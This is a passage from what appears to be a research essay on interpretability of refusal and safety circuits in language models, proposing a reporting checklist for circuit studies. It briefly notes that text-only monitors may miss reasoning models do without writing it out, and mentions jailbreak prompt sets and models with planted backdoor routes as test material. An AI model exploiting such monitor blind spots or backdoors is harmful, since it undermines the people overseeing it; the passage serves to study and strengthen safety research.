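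Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from seeking complete accounts of how models work. Anthropic's team now gives more priority to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another is the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically.

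By this practical standard, a circuit is worth using if it gives better results than simpler methods. That seems right for edits and repairs, where researchers can measure the outcome directly. The standard is harder to apply to claims about future safety, because no benchmark contains attack prompts that have yet to be invented or the effects of future training. A correct account of the mechanism would be more valuable for those claims, but published refusal circuits do not yet provide one.

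### What a report of a safety circuit should state

A paper should begin by stating which of the five claims it makes. For claims about a circuit's place in the model, it should then report:

1. At least ten searches with different seeds, including how often each component recurs and whether every circuit passes the same tests.
2. The overlap between those circuits, next to the overlap expected by chance for circuits with the same number of components in each layer.
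3. The size and faithfulness of circuits found with at least three sparsity penalties, and how much of each smaller circuit lies inside the larger ones.
4. Circuits found with prompts from several separate collections, including one of jailbreaks, with each circuit tested on the other collections.
5. Refusal rates on harmless prompts, including ones that sound alarming, for both the isolated circuit and the edited model.
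6. Random controls with the same number of components in each weight matrix. Nineteen are manageable for training experiments, and 99 for cheaper removal tests.
7. A search for a second circuit that penalises reuse of the first, with the overlap and test results of whatever it finds. If the paper uses the circuit to guide an edit, it should repeat the edit with the second circuit.

A paper that claims only that an edit works can skip most of this list, but it still needs new prompts, harmless prompts and matched controls. The full list requires 60 searches: ten seeds at each of three penalties, ten more for each of two extra datasets, and ten searches for a second circuit. At the speed of *SafeSeek*, they would take about 30 GPU-hours, plus time for testing.

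Anyone who reports a failed search for a second circuit should also show that the method can find one when it exists. Running the same search on the model with two planted backdoor routes would test this. If the search finds the second route there but no second circuit in the model under study, that is reasonable evidence that the model under study has no easily found second circuit.
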